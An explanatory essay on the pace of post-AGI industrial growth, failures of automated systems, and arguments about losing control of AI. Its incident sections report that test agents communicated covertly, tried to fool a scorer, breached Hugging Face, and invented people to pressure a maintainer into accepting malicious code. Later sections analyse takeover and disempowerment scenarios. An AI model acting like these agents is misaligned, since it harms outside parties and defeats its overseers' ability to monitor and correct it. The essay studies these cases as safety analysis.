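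Denain and Rivière think that if demand surges, making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5–10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates assume that people still manage the expansion and do most of the work. They are roughly compatible with Binder's figure of tens of millions of robots within a few years, but only if AI is already good enough to make the robots worth buying.

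There is some historical evidence that output of a single product can grow very fast. In the Second World War, American production of fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold, doubling about every eight months. But this was possible because car factories switched to making military equipment. A single industry can take machines and workers from others, while a whole economy has to make the extra machines itself. Synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency.

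### Chips take longer than gears

Making chips may limit growth more than making mechanical parts such as gears. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, chip production is probably the slowest of the feedback loops through which AI could improve itself. Developers can train a new model in about three months, whereas a chip plant takes years to build and tune.

In Binder's calculation, a slow industry raises costs without stopping growth. Suppose that three years pass between paying for a chip plant and using it, and the economy grows at 0.59 a year, his rate at emergency hours with delays. Investors then have to pay for plants that suit a much larger economy:

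e^(0.59 × 3) ≈ 5.9 times as large

If chip plants would take 1% of all investment without the delay, they would take about 6% with it. An economy could afford that, but only once it was growing steadily. In the first three years after AI became able to do every job, the supply of chips would depend on plants that people had started building before then, and money alone couldn't quickly produce more lithography machines. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay the start of an industrial explosion than to limit its eventual speed.

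### Tasks that resist automation

Binder concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right if AI never automates everything. A commenter on a repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, goes further, arguing that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely one is. That seems fair, because input-output tables don't show whether robots can do tasks such as clearing a jammed conveyor.

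Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links", meaning any tasks that production needs but machines can't do, would limit the growth explosion. They find that, historically, the productivity of American machines and other capital has risen at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general efficiency combined. Automating a task moves it from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast, but the weak links still limit total output. Weak links also limit how much AI can speed up research while people still do part of it. The paper is an early draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers will change.

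Binder replies that the workers freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, all of them could move to that task, and

possible growth = 1 / 0.05 = 20 times

before the economy ran out of workers. That is more than four doublings, by which time he expects engineers to have automated the rest.

This assumes that the freed workers have the right skills and are in the right place. Suppose only a tenth of them could become electricians or move to a remote mine. The workforce for the remaining tasks would rise from 5% of all workers to 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14.5%, so the economy could grow only about threefold. AI that guided beginners step by step, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, would raise that figure. Even so, Lee's scattered last 1% of jobs is a more serious obstacle than one would expect from the percentage.

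Another criticism concerns research. Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* disputes the theory that growth pays for research and research produces more growth, which Davidson relies on, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. It predicts that AI will greatly speed up science and technology, but its growth forecast is orders of magnitude lower. Binder's main result assumes no research, so doubts about research don't affect it. They do weaken the case for Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, which depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

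### Demand and regulation

An industry that doubled its output every year would need buyers for that output. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there would be useful things to make for at least three doublings. But people would also have to be able to pay for them. Trammell and Korinek expect workers' share of income to fall sharply, though their wages might rise or fall. If most income went to the owners of the machines, growth would depend on what those owners wanted, or on governments that taxed them and spent the money.

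Fast growth doesn't strictly require consumer demand either. Factories could sell machines to other factories for years, as long as investors expected to profit eventually, and governments could buy weapons regardless of consumer demand. Slow demand therefore looks like a reason people might choose slower growth, but it wouldn't prevent a determined country from growing fast.

Regulation could have more effect, since new mines, power lines and factories all need permission. Erdil and Besiroglu include it among the nine counterarguments they examine. Binder accepts that rules would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that they could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies could build in the next, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. Every country would also have to go without them permanently, even though any that adopted them could become vastly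 richer within a few years.

His argument assumes that an automated economy could start almost anywhere, but at first it would need TSMC's chips, and TSMC needs ASML's lithography machines. A few governments could therefore delay the first doublings by restricting those exports, though they would lose this advantage once another country could make the machines itself.

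## What goes wrong when automated systems run with nobody watching?

A dark factory often fails quite safely. A machine jams, production stops, and someone finds it in the morning. Automated systems do more damage when they carry on after something has gone wrong, like the press that kept running all night with a broken die. Companies and regulators have published detailed reports on several larger failures of this kind. People were on duty during all of them, but they either weren't looking in the right place or couldn't work out what to do in time.

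### Too fast to correct

The cost of a runaway process is roughly

damage = damage per minute × minutes until somebody stops it

Automation can raise the damage per minute enormously while people take as long as ever to respond.

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A program called a router split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. Knight updated the router to take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to start on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the American stock-market regulator, gives this sequence:

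1. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares each order had already received. Nobody retested the old function, which now had no way of telling when an order was complete.
2. The new software reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician installed it on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked.
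3. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, staff received 97 automatic e-mails about an error that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server kept sending out orders for shares that customers had already received.

In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

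Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. The final positions averaged about $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes, so at a steady rate the account would have passed its limit in the first second. Nobody could have reacted that fast, but an automatic cut-off could have, and Knight already had one for some of another group's trading.

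The engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, so new orders set off the old function there as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, and left it connected to the market while the engineers looked for the fault. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses nearly bankrupted the company.

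Knight's staff could have stopped the router at any time, but they didn't realize soon enough that they should. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have saved most of the money.

### Acting on its own mistakes

Knight's router had almost no checks on its output, but Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had built checks and spare copies into the software that failed in October 2025.

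The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS adds and removes equipment all the time, so one program, the planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three independent copies of another program, the enactor, install the list, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened in its Northern Virginia region on the night of 19 October:

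1. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the installed one and started work, but ran unusually slowly.
2. The planner meanwhile wrote many newer lists, and a faster enactor installed the latest.
3. The slow enactor didn't repeat its check, and replaced the latest list with its old one.
4. The fast enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old list as obsolete, although it was now the one in use.

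All the addresses for the database's main entry point in the region disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped every enactor from installing a new list. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The extra enactors protected AWS if one broke, but here all of them were working, and the fault came from the interaction between two of them.

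Engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost regular contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 am it had reconnected to every server.

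Another automatic safeguard, software that checks the health of AWS's equipment, then caused trouble by testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. It kept removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back. Engineers dealt with this at 9:36 by turning off part of the automatic response.

The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's report gives no figure for financial losses, but heise online's *AWS Outage* notes that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. AWS had lost part of the software that directs programs to virtual servers and starts new servers. Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so the computers themselves hadn't failed.

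This failure is more troubling for self-maintenance than Knight's, because the broken software was partly meant to handle hardware failures. AWS plans to limit how much capacity its health checks can remove, much as Kubernetes slows down when many servers seem to fail together. Such a limit helps against false alarms but can't bring back a deleted list. To restore the list, AWS needed people who could see that the automation's records were wrong and overrule them. It then switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

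### Everyone asking for help at once

Waymo's driverless taxis can contact a person for advice, but the person doesn't take over the driving. One person can help many cars as long as they need help at different times.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But these requests piled up, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

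In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. There were few problems until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above normal. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car seemed to need outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

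The SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though that figure probably counts stops, not cars. Most seriously, it found that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor told reporters that he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road and that the company complied.

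Some made-up numbers show why the queue grew so suddenly. The average number of requests that people are handling at any moment is

requests in progress = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about 7 requests are in progress on average. If the requests are independent, a team of 15 can answer all of them immediately more than 99% of the time. But if a power cut makes every car ask ten times an hour, the company needs 67 people, and its team of 15 can answer only 1,800 of the 8,000 requests that arrive each hour. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

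Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats every car as a separate problem.

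The same weakness could affect any plan to run industry with a few roving experts. One Air Products operator can look after several gas plants from home because the plants rarely break down on the same night. A storm or a faulty software update could stop them all at once.

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask remote workers for help less often. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager explains that the company can now tell cars about a regional power cut, so they don't need to contact a worker at each dark traffic light. This should shorten the queue of requests, and the cars' record on the day suggests that they can usually cope. But it also removes a human check in the unusual conditions for which Waymo had introduced it.

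### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained much of this in 1983 in a short paper, *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft, where designers often regarded the human operator as slow and unreliable and tried to automate the job away. But designers' own mistakes become a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

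Operators who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it, which makes it harder for them to take over from an automated system. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. Someone who has to take over in the middle of an emergency can't do that. And since easy faults no longer reach the operator, those that do are likely to be unusual, so the operator may need more skill than before automation.

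Good automation can also hide a fault. If a boiler has a slow leak, the thermostat runs the boiler for longer and the room stays warm. An operator who looks only at the room temperature sees nothing wrong until the boiler can't keep up.

Bainbridge points out that if a company gives a decision to a computer because the computer can weigh more information and work faster than a person, a person can't check each decision as it happens. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look reasonable. Knight's staff were in this position, with about 1,500 trades a second going through.

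Lisanne Bainbridge thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job. Simulators help only with faults that somebody has foreseen. Nobody had foreseen the collapse at AWS, so its engineers could hardly have rehearsed for it.

### How well do people watch reliable machines?

Experiments mostly support her, although the results depend a lot on what else people have to do. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report the rare times it jumped twice as far. Within about half an hour, they were missing more of the jumps.

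In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested people on a simple flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. In a follow-up experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges did much better.

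The volunteers could see the faults, but once the system seemed predictable they gave their attention to other work. This may be sensible, since a person with three jobs should spend the least time on the one that usually needs no help. The automation in the experiment failed far more often than a commercial power plant or a trading system does, so real operators have even less reason to keep checking. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the same effect in experts and concluded that simple practice didn't cure it.

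Alarms are the obvious solution, but rare faults make even good alarms hard to trust. Suppose a serious fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000. An alarm catches 99% of the faults and also goes off by mistake in 1% of normal hours. Then

share of alarms that are real = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1%

Staff who investigated every alarm would find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. They would probably start to react more slowly, which may explain how a company could leave 97 e-mails unread.

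The evidence on fading skill is more mixed. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A 2025 study in Poland looked at doctors who had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without the AI, they found growths in 28% of examinations before its introduction and 22% after. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have changed too, but the drop is large for experienced doctors over a few months.

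### The attack on Hugging Face

Knight's router, AWS's enactors and Waymo's cars all followed rules that people had written or approved, in circumstances nobody had planned for. AI agents can also devise their own courses of action. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet.

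Cotra and another METR employee, along with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 8 July. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack.

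The trouble started with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it.

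METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions online. Either way, the attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to bypass.

The agents divided up the work. While it was active, one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical. Another paused, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems without permission. Then another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent went ahead, treating the message as authorisation even though it came from an agent and not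 a person.

The agents were less organised than this may suggest, as they also blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Even so, METR found that together they had reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had already turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity, and the company began stopping the test runs. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and later isolated the research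 model's weights.

Warning signs had been appearing for two months. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for help, and later that month a team at OpenAI noticed such messages, along with forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the internal service that held the messages. Security staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, accidentally wiping the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response didn't know that agents had been communicating, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. As at Knight, the warnings didn't reach anyone who understood them and could act.

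OpenAI also has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then, knowing what had happened.

The investigation also faced Bainbridge's problem of checking a computer. METR had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The totals for agents and messages seem reliable,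 but METR's account of what the agents were trying to do is less certain.

### Nineteen actions in Britain

AISI's *Incident Report*, published that same August, describes another case, a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

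In the most serious incident, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. This rate isn't reliable even for the same test, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

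The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this set-up attacked real targets. The set-up explains why nothing blocked them, but it doesn't fully explain why they deceived people, and some agents broke the limits even when they had all the information they needed. AISI can't yet tell whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

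### Noticing and stopping

AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, an alert flagged unusual data leaving AISI's systems, and staff ended every run within an hour. OpenAI's agents had been at work for 11 days before an alert exposed them. At Knight, senior staff saw the problem almost immediately but took most of an hour to stop it. An automatic cut-off would have helped Knight much more than extra monitoring, while OpenAI and AISI needed a person or software to watch the agents as they worked.

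In every case, people still controlled the hardware. Knight could disconnect its router, AWS's engineers could restart their machines, and Waymo could send staff to collect its cars. OpenAI came closest to losing some of that control, because its agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters on the day the alert went off. That access gave them power over the cluster's software, but OpenAI's staff could still stop the runs. As far as METR could tell, the agents were working towards a passing score and weren't trying to keep themselves running, so the incident doesn't show how hard it would be to stop agents that were trying to do so.

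## Could such systems become impossible to stop or steer?

In July 2026 OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. People could lose that kind of power if a hostile AI took it from them. They could also lose it without any AI trying to harm them, if governments and companies stopped needing people, or if machines that copy themselves evolved beyond anyone's control or multiplied too fast for anyone to respond.

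According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That judgement dates from early 2026, so it doesn't account for the Hugging Face attack.

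### Would a hostile AI need people alive?

One argument about AI takeover is partly reassuring:

1. AI runs on chips and electricity that people make and maintain.
2. If everyone died before machines could do that work, the AI would soon stop running.
3. An AI that had stopped running couldn't achieve anything else it was trying to do.
4. So a hostile AI that understood its position wouldn't kill everyone until it could sustain itself.

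Cotra accepts this, and it is one reason she tries to forecast self-sufficiency. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, reached a similar condition by a different route, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for ways in which AI might kill everyone:

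- **Nuclear war.** Exploding all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors.
- **Disease.** A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of germs might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

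The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, and could win people's help and hide its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep working without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed.

Cotra and Vermeer therefore give different reasons why an AI would need to be self-sufficient to wipe out humanity. For Cotra, the AI needs self-sufficiency to survive human extinction, while for Vermeer it needs it to finish killing everyone. Cotra's reason wouldn't apply to an AI that didn't care about its own survival, but Vermeer's still would. Vermeer's reason looks weakest for greenhouse gases, since some stay in the atmosphere for centuries and would keep warming the planet after the AI had stopped.

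A more serious problem is that the argument covers only extinction. Cotra allows that AI systems might take control while still relying on people, whom they could manipulate or force into building whatever the systems lacked. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes a similar point against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It notes that German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and that the whole country then surrendered. The group argues that an AI already in control could bring about extinction at any pace.

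Rotterdam is an imperfect comparison, because Germany already had an army in the country. An AI would need people or robots to enforce its orders, and any people it relied on could refuse to work. If power-grid operators walked out, for instance, blackouts would soon follow. But the operators would first have to know they were working for a hostile AI, and a blackout would shut off their own hospitals and water pumps too.

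As long as machines depend on human work, people have real protection against deliberate extinction and some leverage over an AI that had seized control. Both would disappear once machines could do the work themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "supremacy" for the stage when output would rise if people left. She expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by then, and thinks AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

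### When nobody needs the workers

People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people, though far from perfectly.
2. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It is also because none of them can function without people's work.
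3. AI will do more and more of that work, since companies and countries that use it will outcompete those that don't.
4. As their work matters less, people will lose both kinds of influence.
5. Losses in one area will spread to others. A company that needs few workers can still spend its profits on lobbying the government.
6. People could therefore permanently lose the power to direct society, and eventually even the means to feed themselves.

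This could begin while people were getting richer. Labour now receives about 60% of American national income. Suppose total wages doubled while the economy grew tenfold. Then

labour's share = 60% × 2 / 10 = 12%

Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, workers could buy twice as much as before, but companies would have much less reason to care what they wanted. In absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people couldn't afford necessities.

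Governments depend on their people for taxes, and for soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has done a lot to make governments responsive. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and both countries became democracies within about two generations. A government with automated industry and an automated army would have less reason to invest in education.

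The nearest existing comparison is with countries that live off oil. Their rulers can pay for an army and buy the loyalty of important groups without taxing most of the population. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". He adds that competition between countries would make this hard to avoid. If industrial output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce

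2² = 4 times as much

as an equal rival, including weapons. A country that kept people in their jobs to protect its democracy might therefore be unable to defend itself. Still, Binder doesn't consider this outcome inevitable, because the same machines could build houses and hospitals, and he thinks politics will decide which they make.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power, mostly since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and in 2011 reported no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its people. But these cases don't show what would happen if a government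 could do without its people entirely, which no government has yet been able to do. Norway still needs people for almost everything except its oil income, and even the harshest oil state needs human police.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the machines and paid everyone an income, this would protect people from the economy by making them more dependent on the state. The government would no longer rely on its citizens for revenue. Citizens could still vote, which might be enough to protect them where courts and elections were strong.

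Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. In their scenario, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds hard to reconcile with history. People form opinions about new technology and organise for or against it, often before it has had much effect. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could alone set off a social upheaval that slowed, split or reversed its spread.

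Kulveit and colleagues give resistance some attention. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence public opinion, and governments to use AI to break up protests early. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Workers have the most leverage while companies and governments still need them. A general strike, which would stop nearly everything today, would stop nothing in a fully automated economy. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, especially in the early years, though he doesn't promise that the conflict would end well. To prevent disempowerment, opponents would have to win protections that still held after their labour had lost its value.

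### Machines that evolve

Even a government run entirely by AI might treat people well if its AI systems continued to value human welfare. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that they couldn't keep valuing it indefinitely. His theory, substrate needs convergence ("substrate" means the physical material something is made of), applies only to machines that can completely maintain and reproduce themselves, none of which exist today. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction to the theory, makes the very strong claim that it is impossible in principle to make such machines safe.

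Remmelt Ellen, who has done most to explain Landry's work, helped to edit a summary called *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. It sets out the argument in nine steps:

1. No system, however intelligent, can fully observe, predict or control its surroundings.
2. Machines that repair, upgrade or copy themselves will therefore change in ways that nobody foresees.
3. Some of those changes will make parts of the system better at spreading than its designers intended.
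4. Natural selection will favour those parts.
5. Holding them back would take more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that are best at spreading will replace those that serve the original goals.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines that sustain themselves will outcompete living things.
9. So the machines will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals people gave them.

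Suppose some mining robots run a version of their software that orders slightly more spare parts than they need. These robots last longer, so their version gradually becomes more common, although nobody planned this and it isn't one of the robots' goals. *The convergent dynamic we missed* compares such variants to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes rats less afraid of cats. A cat is then more likely to eat the rat, which lets the parasite reproduce. The parasite redirects the rat's behaviour even though it is far simpler than the rat.

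Landry estimates that this process would wipe out life on Earth in less than 500 years. Ellen gives several reasons why it could go much faster than biological evolution. Factories can produce new hardware in days or months, computers can copy software almost instantly, and the first self-sufficient machines would start with many useful functions built in. These are good reasons to expect faster evolution, but Ellen doesn't derive the 500-year figure from them.

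The argument depends mostly on the claim that no control could be strong enough. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, calls long-term control from outside "strictly impossible". But *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves out the proof and aims only to show that the theory is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen answered that people would first have to spend time understanding the argument's general shape.

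### Would exact copying stop it?

Evolution needs differences that pass from one generation to the next. Computers can largely prevent copying errors from creating any. When a computer copies a program, it can calculate a 256-bit fingerprint from the copy and compare it with the fingerprint of the original. The chance that a random error would leave the fingerprint unchanged is about

1 / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷⁷

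A factory could also make every copy from one protected master instead of from the previous copy. A damaged copy would then have no descendants, so errors couldn't build up over generations.

Ellen replies that differences also arise in other ways. An AI that learns will change its own code, new hardware is never identical atom for atom, and identical parts can have different effects when connected differently. This is a fair answer. The AWS failure, for example, began when two identical programs interfered with each other. Exact copying could stop evolution in a system that never learned anything, but such a system would probably struggle to sustain itself for centuries in a changing world.

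However, control doesn't have to be perfect to work. Suppose an unwanted variant spreads 10% faster than the normal version in each generation, and inspections remove a share *d* of its copies each time. Compared with the normal version, it becomes rarer if

1.10 × (1 − *d*) < 1

which means that *d* must be more than about 9%. Inspectors who missed nine out of ten copies would still win in the long run. So it doesn't follow from the limits of control that control must eventually fail.

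Ellen's best reply is that inspections themselves act as a form of selection. They remove the variants they can detect and leave the rest to spread. For a variant that inspectors can't detect at all, *d* is zero. If it started as one part in a million, it would match the normal version after

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.10) ≈ 145 generations

or about 12 years if each generation took a month. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in much the same way. The outcome would then depend on whether people, or AI systems working for them, could invent new kinds of inspection quickly enough. They would have some advantages. A variant that poisoned the air might hide its code, but it couldn't hide the poison from an air monitor. Noticing the poison wouldn't be enough, though, if the machines had become too widespread for anyone to remove.

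One commenter on the summary pointed out that engineers already run very complicated systems with low failure rates by adding backups and not pushing machines to their limits. Another replied by citing the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in 2024, after two fatal crashes had led to closer checks. The accident shows that problems can get past such checks, but regulators then grounded similar planes and had airlines inspect them, so it doesn't show that failures build up until nobody can stop them.

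The claim that machines and living things need incompatible conditions also seems too strong. Making silicon crystals takes temperatures that would kill a person, but the heat stays inside a furnace. TSMC's plants operate close to large Taiwanese cities. Containing heat and poisons costs money, so selection might favour machines that don't contain them, just as some companies pollute when no law stops them. This is another reason to have controls, but it doesn't show that controls must fail.

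Under Ellen's post *The Control Problem*, one reader suggested that the machines could leave Earth and use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that some would stay because moving would use up resources. The same reader thought the argument might show that control is very hard in practice, but not that it is logically impossible. As an example of lasting restraint, he said India's Hindu majority has never accepted eating cattle. Ellen didn't think examples from human society apply to self-sufficient machines, but said that even a practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

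That weaker conclusion is easier to defend. The pressure Landry and Ellen describe is probably real, especially if several self-sufficient systems compete and the one that devotes the fewest resources to human safety grows fastest. But they haven't shown that every possible form of control would fail under that pressure.

### Gray goo

The best-known story about runaway machines is older. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the nanotechnology pioneer K. Eric Drexler wrote about machines too small to see that could build things molecule by molecule. His warning amounts to this argument:

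1. Someone could build a microscopic machine that copies itself using common materials.
2. Every copy could also copy itself, so their number would grow exponentially.
3. Such machines could be tougher and more efficient than the bacteria and plants they competed with.
4. If they escaped, they could therefore destroy the living world before anyone managed to stop them.

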